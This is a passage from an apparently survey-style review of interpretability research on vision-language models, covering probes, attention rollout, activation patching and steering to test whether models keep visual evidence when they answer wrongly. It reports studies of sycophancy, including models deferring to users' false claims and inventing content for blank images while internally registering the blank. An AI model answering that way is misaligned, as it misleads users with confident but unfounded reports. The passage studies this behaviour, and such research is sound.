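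A reading of a model's internal state can also match the right answer without containing any information about the picture. Zhang used the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer state into word predictions. When a model wrongly answered "no" to a question about an object, the middle layers ranked "yes" first at some point in 95% to 100% of cases. When it wrongly answered "yes", they ranked "no" first in fewer than 5%. Middle layers that favoured "yes" for every picture would produce the same pattern. A test of whether the right answer is present therefore needs enough cases where that answer is "yes" and enough where it is "no".

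### Evidence behind ordinary mistakes

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often a model has the evidence for the right answer when it makes an ordinary mistake, without user pressure or a deliberate conflict with its priors. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in everyday photographs, and listed the possible answers in each question. The full set contained 6,074 images.

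Veikherman and colleagues' probe ranks words. For a yellow car, it applies the logit lens at every layer to the visual tokens inside a box around the car. A token's score is the share of rival colour words that rank below "yellow". If "yellow" ranks above nine of ten rivals, the score is 0.9, even if hundreds of unrelated words rank higher. The probe averages the scores over the tokens in the box, which gives one number per layer, and a logistic regression uses these numbers to predict whether the car is yellow. The researchers trained the regression on human annotations of which attributes each object had and which it lacked.

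A second probe checks whether the model located the car. The best version measures how much attention goes from the question's words to the car's region compared with the rest of the picture. The combined probe reports evidence only if both parts do. It scored an object with an attribute higher than one without it 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% of the time for Qwen. A simpler method, which used only the probability of the right word and not those of competing words, did so 80% and 78% of the time.

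The combined probe found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each picture, enough to weaken the evidence but not enough to make the question unanswerable. Let m be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original picture, and let m₋ be that share after the noise. If μ is the true share of errors in which the model had the evidence, then

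μ ≥ 1 − m / m₋

The bound assumes that the probe outputs "no evidence" at least as often for errors in which the evidence is truly missing as it does for the noisy pictures. These errors make up a share 1 − μ of all errors, so they alone contribute at least m₋(1 − μ) to m. Rearranging m ≥ m₋(1 − μ) gives the bound.

If a model makes 100 errors, and the probe finds no evidence in 20 of the original pictures and 50 of the noisy ones, then m = 0.2 and m₋ = 0.5. If the evidence were missing from the model in more than 40 of the errors, the probe would find no evidence in at least half of those, which is more than 20. The evidence was therefore missing in at most 40 errors and present in the model in at least 60.

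For the real data, the lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These figures imply that the probe found no evidence in roughly 69% of LLaVA's errors and 77% of Qwen's after the researchers added noise. The researchers also estimated an upper bound by blurring everything around the object to make it stand out. The blur raised the probe's detection rate for LLaVA only from 86.5% to 88.8%, so this bound rules out very little.

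The assumption is plausible, but nobody can check it directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. It could fail when an object has a typical colour. Suppose the encoder recognises a fire engine but loses its colour. The visual tokens may still favour "red", since fire engines are usually red, and the probe would detect evidence that did not come from this picture. Noise that makes the engine harder to recognise would also weaken that cue. The probe would then find no evidence more often in the noisy pictures than in the errors they are supposed to represent. If it found no evidence in only 25% of the errors that truly lacked it, the bound in the example would fall from 60% to 1 − 20/25, or 20%.

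Some of the errors may be disagreements about color names. The answer key counted off-white as grey and beige as white, so a model that called an off-white wall "white" was marked wrong.

Veikherman and colleagues also increased the attention from text positions to the object's region. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, since extra attention should help most when there is visual evidence to find. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so too little attention to the object is at best part of the explanation.

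### Redrawing the picture from the visual tokens

A probe tests only for the facts its designers chose. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li and colleagues instead tried to reconstruct the whole image from the visual tokens taken after the language model's final layer. They studied prior conflict, using pictures of animals with an abnormal number of legs. Three models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, got almost every question about these pictures wrong.

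For each picture, Li and colleagues took 256 visual tokens from the model and passed them through a small network to an image generator. Two people then looked at the redrawn pictures and reported the animal, its colour and its number of legs. The redrawn pictures kept the abnormal number of legs in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and in 97.8% for each of the other two models. In further tests on 50 pictures per attribute, abnormal colours, sizes and weights remained in 92% to 98% of cases.

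The researchers trained the small network and the generator only on ordinary photographs because an image generator fills in missing detail from what it has learned. If the training had included altered animals, the generator might have added a fifth leg to a horse even when the visual tokens contained no trace of one. A generator trained on ordinary animals would tend to draw four legs, so a fifth very probably comes from the tokens.

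The model's answer comes from the last text position and does not use the final-layer visual tokens. These tokens are still informative because each layer computes its visual states from those of the layer below. If the fifth leg can be recovered from the final-layer tokens, the information must also have been present in the earlier layers, where the text positions could use it.

As with the Go boards, however, people did the counting. A model could preserve the shapes of five legs without representing the number five. Another result from Li and colleagues fits that possibility. They told six models either to consider only the picture or to ignore it, and counted a success only when a model favoured the picture's answer in the first case and the usual answer in the second. For abnormal counts, the models succeeded in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 60.4% when a sentence stated the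 abnormal count instead. The sentence made the task easier in more than one way, one of which was that the models no longer had to count. The redrawn pictures therefore show that the encoder and the visual tokens kept the legs, but not that a correct count reached the output decision and was overridden there by prior knowledge.

### What models do with a blank picture

Hong and Quan tested missing images by replacing each picture with a black one. They kept the question the same and applied no user pressure. They calculated three scores for each of 9,000 model-question pairs, covering nine models and 1,000 questions.

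Latent Anomaly Detection measures whether the model registers the blank. It uses a fixed set of statements such as "The image is completely black." If S(a | picture) is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to statement a, the score is

LAD = maxₐ [S(a | black) − S(a | original)]

A score above 1.5 counts as registering the blank and means that at least one of the statements became about 4.5 times as likely per token. The Visual Necessity Score measures how much the model's next-word probabilities differ between the original picture and the black one. The Competition Score compares the likelihood of the model's actual reply to the black picture with that of a statement acknowledging the blank.

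The first two scores and the content of the reply place each pair in one of four categories:

| Category | Registers the blank | Word probabilities depend on the picture | Reply to the black picture | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Not considered | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | Hardly | Not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Answers as if the picture had content | 28.1% |
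| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses or mentions the blank | 47.8% |

In one case of visual sycophancy, Pixtral-12B received a black image and a question about where some pieces of fruit had probably come from. It answered that they came from a grocery store, "as indicated by the presence of a grocery bag". Some replies in the language-shortcut category are harmless by comparison. For example, one model correctly explained what the investment firm Fidelity does, which it could do without an image.

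Earlier versions of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9%. They assigned a pair to this category whenever the Competition Score was above zero, on the assumption that any reply to a black picture must be invented. The score was above zero for 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs that reached this step, because a model's own reply is almost always more likely, token for token, than a sentence someone else has written. This method counted 4,299 explicit refusals as sycophancy. The corrected version checks the content of the reply, and the share falls to 28.1%. Hong and Quan withdrew their claims that visual sycophancy dominates and that models no longer refuse.

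After correction, visual sycophancy accounts for 71.8% of Pixtral-12B's pairs, 34.3% of Llama 3.2 11B's and 0.9% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. It is more common in the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL than in the 7-billion one (40.1% against 25.5%), so a larger model is not necessarily more likely to report that it sees nothing.

Hong and Quan also had two people read 150 pairs of replies without seeing the scores. Of the 25 cases of visual sycophancy on which the readers agreed, 20 contained a direct answer and no sign that the picture was blank. Reading those replies would not have revealed that the black picture had made statements about blankness more likely.

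Hong and Quan's probes confirm that the models' hidden states contain information about whether the picture is blank. In eight of the nine models, a probe at the last text position separated black pictures from ordinary ones almost perfectly from the first layer. In Llama 3.2 11B, the probe failed at the first layer and succeeded completely by the fourth, as expected for a model in which picture information enters through separate cross-attention layers. However, black pictures differ so much from ordinary ones that this is an easy test. Hong and Quan now conclude only that the model registers the missing picture, and they do not claim that it uses this information when it replies.

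### How far the results carry over to a user's false claim

The results about visual tokens apply to framing better than the difference in subject suggests. With a causal mask, text after the picture cannot change the visual tokens, so if they encode the third player or the fifth leg when the question is neutral, they encode it equally well when a false claim follows. Conflict with prior knowledge may even be the harder test, because that knowledge is built into the same weights that process the visual tokens and could have distorted them. Framing errors also occur on questions that the model answered correctly without pressure, so apart from lucky guesses, the visual evidence should be present more often than in Veikherman and colleagues' sample of mistakes.

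Most framing errors about plainly visible things are therefore unlikely to come from a loss of the picture's content in the visual tokens. This conclusion is less secure when the claim comes before the picture, or when the model's design lets words alter the visual tokens. The evidence also doesn't cover counting. Veikherman and colleagues point out that their probe would need a way to group patches into separate objects before it could handle a question such as "How many cars are there?"

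Their object probe is a partial exception to the rule that a later claim cannot affect the reading. It measures attention from the question's words, and a claim that comes before those words can change their attention. If the combined probe detected less evidence after a false claim, the drop would have to come from the object probe, and it would show that the model's attention had shifted rather than that the visual tokens had lost information.

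All three accounts of the football error are compatible with intact visual tokens. They differ over what happens when the text positions use information from those tokens. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to examine the text positions, where the user's words and the picture's content mix.

The results on blank pictures are the least applicable to user framing. Hong and Quan varied the picture and kept the words fixed, so they did not measure the effect of the words. A missing picture is also much easier to detect than a third player. The results do show that a model can detect that something is wrong with a request and still answer as if nothing were. A question about "these pieces of fruit" also resembles a leading question when the picture is black.

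Most probes in studies of real user pressure have targeted the model's behaviour rather than what the image shows. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes on language models, without images, to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. Such a probe can predict that the model will give in, but it does not show whether the model still encodes the right answer. *Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper that introduced the MM-SY benchmark, did probe vision-language models. It compared one model with two versions trained against sycophancy. Probe accuracy reached about 65% by layer 11 in all three, and after that it was higher in the retrained versions. This suggests that the training mainly changed the later layers, but a false claim could still take effect in other layers of each model.

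## Whether framing changes where the model looks

Under the changed-processing account, a user's false claim causes the text positions to take different information from the picture. Attention weights are the obvious place to check for this. The most detailed study of wording and attention, by Fan and colleagues, varied the format of the question rather than the user's opinion, so it can show that wording changes attention but not that a false claim does.

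### One question in three forms

Fan and colleagues took open questions that a model had answered correctly from two benchmarks, GQA and SeedBench, and rewrote them in yes/no and multiple-choice form. For example, "What is the material of the chair?" became "Is the chair made of leather?" and a choice between leather, fabric, wood and plastic. If the model got either new version wrong, they counted the correct answer as lost.

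Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each lost more than 15% of their correct answers on GQA. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost up to 26% on GQA and up to 38% on SeedBench, and counting and spatial relations were among the tasks with the largest losses.

These rates probably overstate the effect of format. GPT-5.1 wrote the new versions, and human raters found a wrong answer attached to 3.5% of the yes/no versions and 5.2% of the multiple-choice versions of open questions. The model also had two chances to fail. If it got 8% of questions wrong in each form for reasons unrelated to format, it would still lose about 15% of its answers.

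### How attention rollout works

A raw attention weight shows how much one position takes from another within a single layer. By the middle of the model, the position of the word "chair" may already hold information from the picture. A later position that attends to "chair" can then take in visual information without attending to the picture. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, a three-step method that accounts for such indirect routes.

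1. Average the attention heads in each layer to get one table of weights, W. Each row shows what share one position takes from every position.
2. Allow for the fact that a layer adds to the existing hidden state and does not replace it. Rollout does this by mixing W equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for keeping the old state: A = ½W + ½I.
3. Multiply the tables of all L layers: R = A(L) · … · A(2) · A(1).

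Each entry in R is the sum of the strengths of all routes from an input token to a later position, where a route's strength is the product of the weights along it. For example, suppose a model has two layers and three positions: a visual token, a question word and the answer position. In the first layer, the question word gives 0.6 of its attention to the visual token, and the answer position attends only to itself. In the second layer, the answer position gives 0.1 to the visual token and 0.5 to the question word. After the halving in step 2, the direct route has a strength of 0.05, and the route through the question word has a strength of 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Rollout therefore gives the visual token a total of 0.125, most of it from the indirect route.

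The causal mask complicates this because every later position can attend to the early ones. Early tokens therefore collect weight whatever they contain, and the image usually comes early. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias, and Fan and colleagues rescaled the weights to correct for it. When *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to models that generate text, large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches, possibly because of the mask.

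Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so a large attention weight counts the same whether the token passes on a lot of information or almost none. It leaves out the networks that transform each hidden state between attention steps. Averaging the heads can hide a single head that finds the third player. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that rollout describes how information could spread through attention, not how the hidden states develop. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also doesn't show which answer the information supports.

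The original tests of rollout gave mixed results. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small language model to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, and measured each word's importance by blanking it out. In the last layer, rollout had a correlation of 0.71 with importance, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. For a larger model that judged the sentiment of sentences, they used gradients to measure importance instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

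### Less attention to the target

Fan and colleagues measured attention on 10,000 questions from GQA and 300 from V*, a benchmark of high-resolution pictures with small targets. Annotators had drawn boxes around the relevant objects. They used attention rollout to calculate how much attention went from the answer to the whole picture, which they call visual energy, and how much went to the area inside the box. The picture came before the question, so in a causal model such as Qwen2.5-VL any difference between framings had to arise at the text positions.

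In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention to the target on GQA fell from 19% with open-ended questions to about 12% with yes/no questions and 13% with multiple-choice questions. On V* it fell by roughly half. The remaining attention was more spread out, and more of it went to "sink" tokens, which are patches that attract attention despite showing little of interest. Attention was similar across the three question forms in the early layers and diverged in layers 12 to 22, where this model combines image and text. The phrasing of the question caused about three times as much variation as the instruction after it, such as "Answer with Yes or No."

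Part of the drop for multiple choice may come simply from the longer prompt. Attention weights sum to one, so extra words reduce the picture's share even if the picture's scores stay the same. If the picture has 0.30 of the weight and a list of options takes 0.20 of the new total, the picture's share falls to 0.24. But a yes/no question is about as long as an open one, so length cannot explain the drop there.

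Attention to the target fell similarly in other models. Gemma 3 was a partial exception, because yes/no questions sometimes raised its attention to the picture as a whole even though less of it fell on the target.

### Restoring the attention

A drop in attention may be harmless if a yes/no question requires less visual information. Fan and colleagues therefore changed the attention weights directly while keeping the prompt the same.

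One intervention raised attention to the whole picture. The researchers divided the visual energy of the open form by that of the yes/no or multiple-choice form. They then reran the constrained form, multiplying the weights on all visual tokens by this ratio in every head and layer and reducing the weights on other tokens. The other intervention raised attention only inside the target's box and lowered it elsewhere in the picture, so that the picture's total share of attention stayed the same. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

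| Intervention | V*, yes/no | V*, multiple choice | GQA, yes/no | GQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the whole picture | +2.7 | +1.6 | about +0.2 | about +0.2 |
| More attention to the target | +2.0 | +2.9 | about +1.3 | about +1.3 |

Accuracy on V* also rose steadily as the researchers increased the multiplier, which is causal evidence that attention affects answers to constrained questions. On GQA, the location of attention mattered more than the amount.

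Fan and colleagues go further and call the misplaced attention the principal cause of the lost accuracy, but the gains from correcting it look too small for that. On V*, the corrections add between five and nine correct answers out of 300. On GQA, they add 1.3 points, while the losses exceed 15% of the correct open answers. These two GQA figures measure different things, but correcting a principal cause should recover more than this. The interventions may have only partly restored the open pattern, since the researchers took the ratio from rollout, which combines all the layers, and applied it to the raw weights within each layer.

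Another difficulty is that the second intervention uses human annotations to point the model to the right object. That can correct errors unrelated to framing, as Veikherman and colleagues found when they increased attention to objects in cases where the model had made ordinary mistakes. If framing caused the errors by moving attention, the same boost should help open questions less than constrained ones, and imposing the constrained attention pattern on an open question should make the model fail. Fan and colleagues later trained extra input tokens that restore attention without annotations, which may fix the errors but does not show whether shifted attention caused them.

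A model can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. In an example of prior conflict from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B was shown an Audi logo with a fifth circle added. It attended strongly to all five circles in the final layer but answered "4". *InCue* (2026) pulls attention towards the target while the model runs. When a model started from a confident wrong answer, the extra attention narrowed that answer's lead over the right one but often didn't change the final answer.

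### Attention under a false claim

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to the football example. They gave three Qwen models a video with either a neutral question, such as "How many people are in this video?", or a false claim, such as "I can clearly see THREE children running, do you agree?" They then measured the share of the answer tokens' attention that went to the video.

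The false claim lowered this share in all three models. In the model without instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), it fell by 0.019 on average, fairly evenly across the layers. In the two instruction-tuned models it fell by about 0.053, with little change in the early layers and a drop of about 0.15 by layer 27. This matches the models' behaviour, since instruction-tuned versions also rejected false claims less often than untuned ones (29.1% against 37.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B).

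However, the example prompts differ in more than the claim. The neutral one is an open question, while the other calls for a yes or no, and Fan and colleagues found that this change alone lowers attention to the target. The claim also adds words, which automatically take a share of the attention. The researchers describe their attention results as correlational and acknowledge that they did not include matching true statements, which would be needed to distinguish deference to a false claim from a tendency to agree with anything.

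They also tested more directly whether the answer depended on the video, by replacing it with random noise. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this changed the next-word probabilities by a KL divergence of 1.98 with neutral prompts and 0.10 with prompts that suggested an answer, where zero means no change. With the suggestive prompts, the video had almost no effect on the next word, but not necessarily because the model attended to it less. If the wording makes "yes" nearly certain, the probabilities will hardly change, whatever the hidden states contain.

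*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the medical benchmark, reports that pressure shifts attention from the image to the words that apply the pressure, most strongly in layers 10 to 25. Some shift was inevitable, because the neutral prompts contained no such words. The early version of the MM-SY paper, *Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?*, also attributes sycophancy partly to too little attention to visual tokens in the higher layers.

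A cleaner comparison gives a different result. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) asked four models 2,000 questions about pictures, with a retrieved document that was either true or false. The two prompts differed only in the claimed answer, such as the colour of a bus. In the late layers, the false version raised the picture's share of attention by about 0.04 in InternVL3-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B and by 0.01 in LLaVA-1.6, but lowered it by 0.01 in a much smaller LLaVA model. The claim came from a document, not a user. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) found a modest drop instead when a chest X-ray came with the wrong report.

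The results on added claims and on false claims may be compatible. Adding any claim could take attention away from the picture, while a conflict between the claim and the picture could bring some of that attention back. A study that compares a false claim only with a neutral question cannot separate these effects.

Basavaraj and Chandel also compared the questions that came with a false document with one another. When a question where the model followed the text was paired with one where it followed the picture, the picture's share was lower for the text-following question 69% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. This fits the changed-processing account, but a small or unclear object might both attract less attention and make the model more likely to follow the text.

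It also matters which positions researchers measure. Sethuraman and colleagues measured attention from the answer's tokens, and Basavaraj and Chandel from the last position of the prompt. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to the picture from different positions in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using counting tasks without any user claim. When the model answered at once, blocking attention from the last part of the prompt or from the answer's own tokens did not reduce accuracy, but blocking it from the question's words did. A fall in attention from the answer position may therefore make no difference to a short answer such as "two". When the model reasoned in writing first, access to the picture during the answer did matter.

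Experiments on sycophancy in language models also show that a shift in attention can be either a cause or a by-product. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), the head whose attention moved most had no causal effect on the behaviour. But in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, the heads most closely linked to sycophancy concentrated their attention on the later part of the dialogue, including the user's disagreement, and steering them reduced sycophancy.

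### Selection from a finished picture

Suppose a false claim does turn the model's attention away from the third player. Pylyshyn would not count this as a change in perception, because he places attention before early vision. But critics such as Wu hold that attentional selection can help compute what a person perceives.

When a causal model receives the picture before the text, the text positions select from visual tokens that have already been computed. Pylyshyn's reading fits well for a fact that a single token already carries, such as the colour of a shirt. If a text position attends elsewhere, it doesn't pick up the colour, but the model's representation of the shirt stays the same.

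A count may be different. If no visual token holds the number of players, the model has to compute it at a text position from several visual tokens, and selecting those tokens is part of the computation. Leaving out the third player would then produce a count of two. Wu's reading would fit this case better, because the claim would have changed what the model worked out from the picture as well as what it reported. Probes on visual tokens have not established where the model computes the number, so it is unclear which reading applies to the football photograph.

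The comparison with eye movements is misleading in three ways. A person looking at the two players in front sees only a blurred third player at the edge of vision, but the encoder processes all three at the same resolution, and any later text position can draw on the result. Eyes also point at one place at a time, whereas Janus-Pro 7B computes 960 sets of attention weights for every position, from 32 heads in each of 30 layers. Finally, the encoder's output for a patch of grass may carry information about the player beside it, so low attention to a player's box does not prove that the model missed that player.

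A closer human parallel may be someone who has seen the whole photograph and answers from memory, with the claim influencing which details they recall. Eye movements are a better comparison for models that crop and zoom while they reason.

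## What happens when internal states are swapped or steered

Probes and attention measurements don't show whether a model's answer depends on a particular hidden state. Researchers usually test this with activation patching. They run a model twice, save hidden states from one run (the donor), and use them to replace the corresponding states in the other run (the receiver). They then let the receiver continue and check whether its answer has changed.

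### Swapping states between two runs

For the football photograph, the donor would be the run with the neutral question, which ends in "three", and the receiver would be the run with the hint, which ends in "two". Suppose a researcher replaces the hidden state at the last position after layer 20. The log-ratio D = log [p(three) / p(two)] measures the result more finely than the answer does. The swap removes this share of the hint's effect:

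R = [D(swap) − D(hint)] / [D(neutral) − D(hint)]

If D is 2 with the neutral question and −1 with the hint, a swap that raises it to 0.5 removes half of the hint's effect (R = 0.5) and changes the answer from "two" to "three". A swap that raises D only to −0.1 removes 30% of the effect (R = 0.3), but the answer stays "two". Counting only changed answers would miss the effect of this smaller shift.

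The model's architecture fixes the outcome of some swaps in advance, so they would not help to locate the error. After the final layer, the state at the last position determines the answer, so replacing it there always gives R = 1. Replacing the states at every position after any one layer also gives R = 1, because the later layers compute only from those states. This swap is not quite possible when only one of the prompts contains a hint, because the hint's positions have no counterpart in the neutral run. Replacing only the visual tokens gives R = 0 if the hint came after the photograph, because those tokens are identical in both runs.

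When a less predictable swap changes the answer, the swapped state must have carried something sufficient to change it, but it may be unclear what. The state from the neutral run might contain a count of three, or it might only lack the user's "two", which would let later layers count the players from the visual tokens without interference. A donor run on a photograph of five players would distinguish these cases. If the answer became "five", the state carried a count. If it became "three", the swap had only removed the user's influence.

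An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because other positions may hold the same information and compensate for the swap, or the donor's state may have lacked the information needed to correct the error.

### A blue banana with a yellow banana's states

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used activation patching to study prior conflict without any claim from a user. They had ten models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, name the colours of 493 objects in altered pictures, such as the blue banana. They measured how strongly a model encoded the altered colour by the distance between its hidden states for the altered picture and for an ordinary picture of the same object. Depending on the model, the average distance for correct answers was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for wrong ones. The distance was almost no help in predicting whether the model would answer correctly.

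Across seven of the models, success correlated strongly (0.847) with how far the altered colour led the usual one in the final layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models see the colour but fail at arbitration, their word for weighing the picture against prior knowledge. But the correlation adds little support for this conclusion, because they counted an item as a success when the altered colour led in the final layer. They were therefore correlating the average size of the altered colour's lead with how often it led.

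For the swaps, the receiver processed the blue banana and the donor processed an ordinary yellow one, with the same question. The researchers replaced the receiver's states with the donor's at a layer near the crossover, the point from which "blue" stays above "yellow" in the logit lens ranking. They tested 100 pictures on each of nine models. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed from the altered colour to the usual one, with models ordered by crossover depth.

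| Model | Depth of crossover | All positions replaced | Visual tokens only | Text positions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 7B | 36% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 72% | 72% | 2% |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 60% | 58% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 78% | 77% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 73% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 84% | 84% | 0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68% | 67% | 0% |
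| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 63% | 51% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 82% | 57% | 0% |

Replacing only the last position changed 0% to 1% of answers, compared with 60% to 84% for the whole sequence. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues regard the whole-sequence result as causal proof that these layers settle the conflict between picture and prior. But a whole-sequence swap has to produce this result at any layer. Once every position holds a state from the yellow-banana run, the later layers repeat that run, at least for the first word of the answer, so the model says "yellow", which is the correct answer for the picture in that run.

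The researchers also infer that the mechanism works in only one direction, because none of the 900 swaps changed an answer from the usual colour to the altered one. The choice of donor explains this result too, because every donor run had processed an ordinary picture and so could not introduce the altered colour.

Replacing only the visual tokens is more informative, because the text positions still contain any information already copied from the blue banana. In seven of the nine models, this swap changed about as many answers as replacing everything. The later layers of these models must still have been taking the colour from the visual tokens, so the swap amounted to replacing the picture. This reliance on the visual tokens also explains why changing only the last position had no effect, since that position could receive "blue" again one layer later.

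Swapping visual tokens had a weaker effect in InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute this to differences in architecture that disappear in larger models. The timing of the crossover may also explain it. These two models had the latest crossovers, so colour information had more layers in which to reach the text positions before the swap. Their larger versions crossed over earlier.

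No swap in this study repaired a wrong answer. Testing the misreport account directly would require inserting states from a run that answered "blue" to the blue banana into a run that answered "yellow" to the same picture. The evidence for the arbitration account here is the similar encoding in successes and failures, which is correlational.

### Why swaps did not correct yes/no errors

Zhang seems to have found the opposite, that changing internal states has almost no effect. The study used yes/no questions about objects, with neither user pressure nor a deliberate prior conflict. When examined with the logit lens, some middle layer ranked the right answer first in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 68.5% of InternVL3-8B's, though a general leaning towards "yes" in those layers could explain part of this.

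Zhang replaced the state at the first token, the last visual token or the last text token, one position at a time. No combination of layer and position corrected any of 50 errors in LLaVA or 44 in Qwen, and the best combination in InternVL3 corrected one of 50. With samples this small, the true rates could be as high as 7% to 11%. Zhang also replaced the outputs of individual attention heads in Qwen and reports no corrections in 12,600 runs. Both figures are uncertain, because the layers, positions, heads and pairs listed in the paper multiply to 100,800 runs, and an appendix mentions one correction.

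Zhang found almost no effect from replacing single positions, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found the same when they replaced only the last one. Their large effects came from replacing all positions or all visual tokens. Zhang did not try this, and it would have given the model a different image.

Zhang's choice of donors creates another problem. The donor run had to be correct, and its true answer had to be the opposite of the receiver's true answer. Suppose a picture contains a chair but the model says there is none. The donor must then come from a question that the model correctly answered "no". Its state carries "no", the same wrong answer the receiver already gave, so swapping it in would not correct the error even if the state completely controlled the answer.

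Zhang set the rule to stop the donor from imposing its own correct answer. But on yes/no questions, the rule excludes every donor that could supply the correct answer. The lack of corrections is therefore no evidence that the middle-layer states don't affect the answer.

One attention head in layer 20 of InternVL3 was an exception. Replacing its output at the last text position corrected 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. The donors' answers were again wrong for the receiver, so the donors probably did not supply the right answer. In the second sample, replacing the head's output with random noise of the same size corrected seven errors, and replacing it with zeros corrected five. Replacing the next head in the same layer corrected none. Part of the effect may come from removing a signal from this head that normally favours the wrong answer.

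A different kind of patching does find effects on the same benchmark. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, added enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce five models to guessing. They then restored one component at a time from the undisturbed run. Depending on the model, 26 to 48 components had effects that differed reliably between correct and wrong answers.

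Restoring a whole group of these components together had only about a third of the sum of their separate effects. The components therefore carry much of the same information, which is another reason why replacing one can leave an answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues also found that components which usually supported the right answer supported the wrong one when the model made an error. The method itself should produce some reversal, because restoring part of a run that ended in a wrong answer should move the output towards that answer.

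### One picture and two instructions

Changing the words but not the picture avoids most of these difficulties. Li and colleagues did this in *Seeing or Knowing?* with the instructions "Consider only the image" and "Ignore the image". One picture showed the Eiffel Tower in a desert. When asked what surrounds the tower, a model succeeded only if it favoured "desert" after the first instruction and "cityscape" after the second.

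Six models succeeded an average of 14.7% of the time when a picture gave the facts and 43.4% when a sentence gave the same facts. They were about equally good at ignoring a picture (68.9%) and a sentence (69.5%). But when told to follow the picture, they did so only 45.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the sentence.

The models succeeded too rarely for the researchers to compare their internal states under the two instructions, so the researchers first trained them on 1,136 examples of the task, which raised the success rate to 52.7%. They then swapped attention outputs at the last position between a run with one instruction and a run with the other. The visual tokens were the same in both runs because the picture came before the instruction. Swapping the outputs across one band of consecutive layers was enough to change which answer the model favoured.

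The band lay in the middle or upper part of every model, and its depth varied with the design. Li and colleagues call it narrow, but in Qwen3.5-4B, where it was widest, it covered 12 layers. Swapping at the last position probably worked here partly because the swap changed several layers in a row, so the receiver could not regain the original information in the next layer.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) also keeps an altered picture fixed and swaps states between a prompt that asks what the picture shows and one that asks for prior knowledge. It swaps them in both directions, which tests whether a component can restore the visual answer as well as suppress it.

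The swapped attention outputs might have carried the word "desert" itself, and not a choice to rely on the picture. The next experiment by Li and colleagues makes this less likely. They trained a direction u, a vector of length one, so that swapping only the part of the state along u would change the answer:

h̃ = h − (u·h)u + (u·h′)u

Here h is the receiver's state at the last position and h′ is the donor's. They then removed the donor and the instruction, and set the part along u to a fixed number c:

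h̃ = h − (u·h)u + cu

Each model had one value of c for following the picture and another for following prior knowledge. These values were the same for every question, so they could not encode a specific answer such as "desert" or "red". They had to influence which source of information the model used.

This kind of intervention, called steering, worked in the original models without the extra training. They succeeded on 37.7% of pictures with steering and no instruction, compared with 14.7% with instructions alone. Steering in a random direction succeeded on 5.9%. Even with steering, the models favoured the picture's answer in only 54.7% of the cases where they should have, so this direction is not the only obstacle to using the picture.

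The researchers trained the direction to control the choice, so its success does not prove that models normally make the choice this way. The instruction "Ignore the image" is also quite different from a false claim, because a user who wrongly says that there are two players has not asked the model to disregard the photograph. The experiment did not measure whether such a claim moves the model's internal state along the same direction.

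### X-rays with the wrong report

If a model detects that a text is wrong but doesn't report it, steering might make it report the error. Eldagla and colleagues tried this with four models, which had to say whether a chest X-ray supported a written report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. The false information came from a report that a search system might retrieve, not from a user's opinion.

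None of the models labeled any of the 972 mismatched pairs as contradictory. Qwen2-VL labeled the report as supported by the X-ray in at least 99% of cases. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave no valid answer in 61% to 79% of cases, depending on the kind of mismatch, so its lack of contradiction labels is less informative.

To steer InternVL2-8B, the researchers subtracted its average hidden state for matched pairs from its average for mismatched pairs:

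d = mean(mismatched) − mean(matched), and h̃ = h + αd

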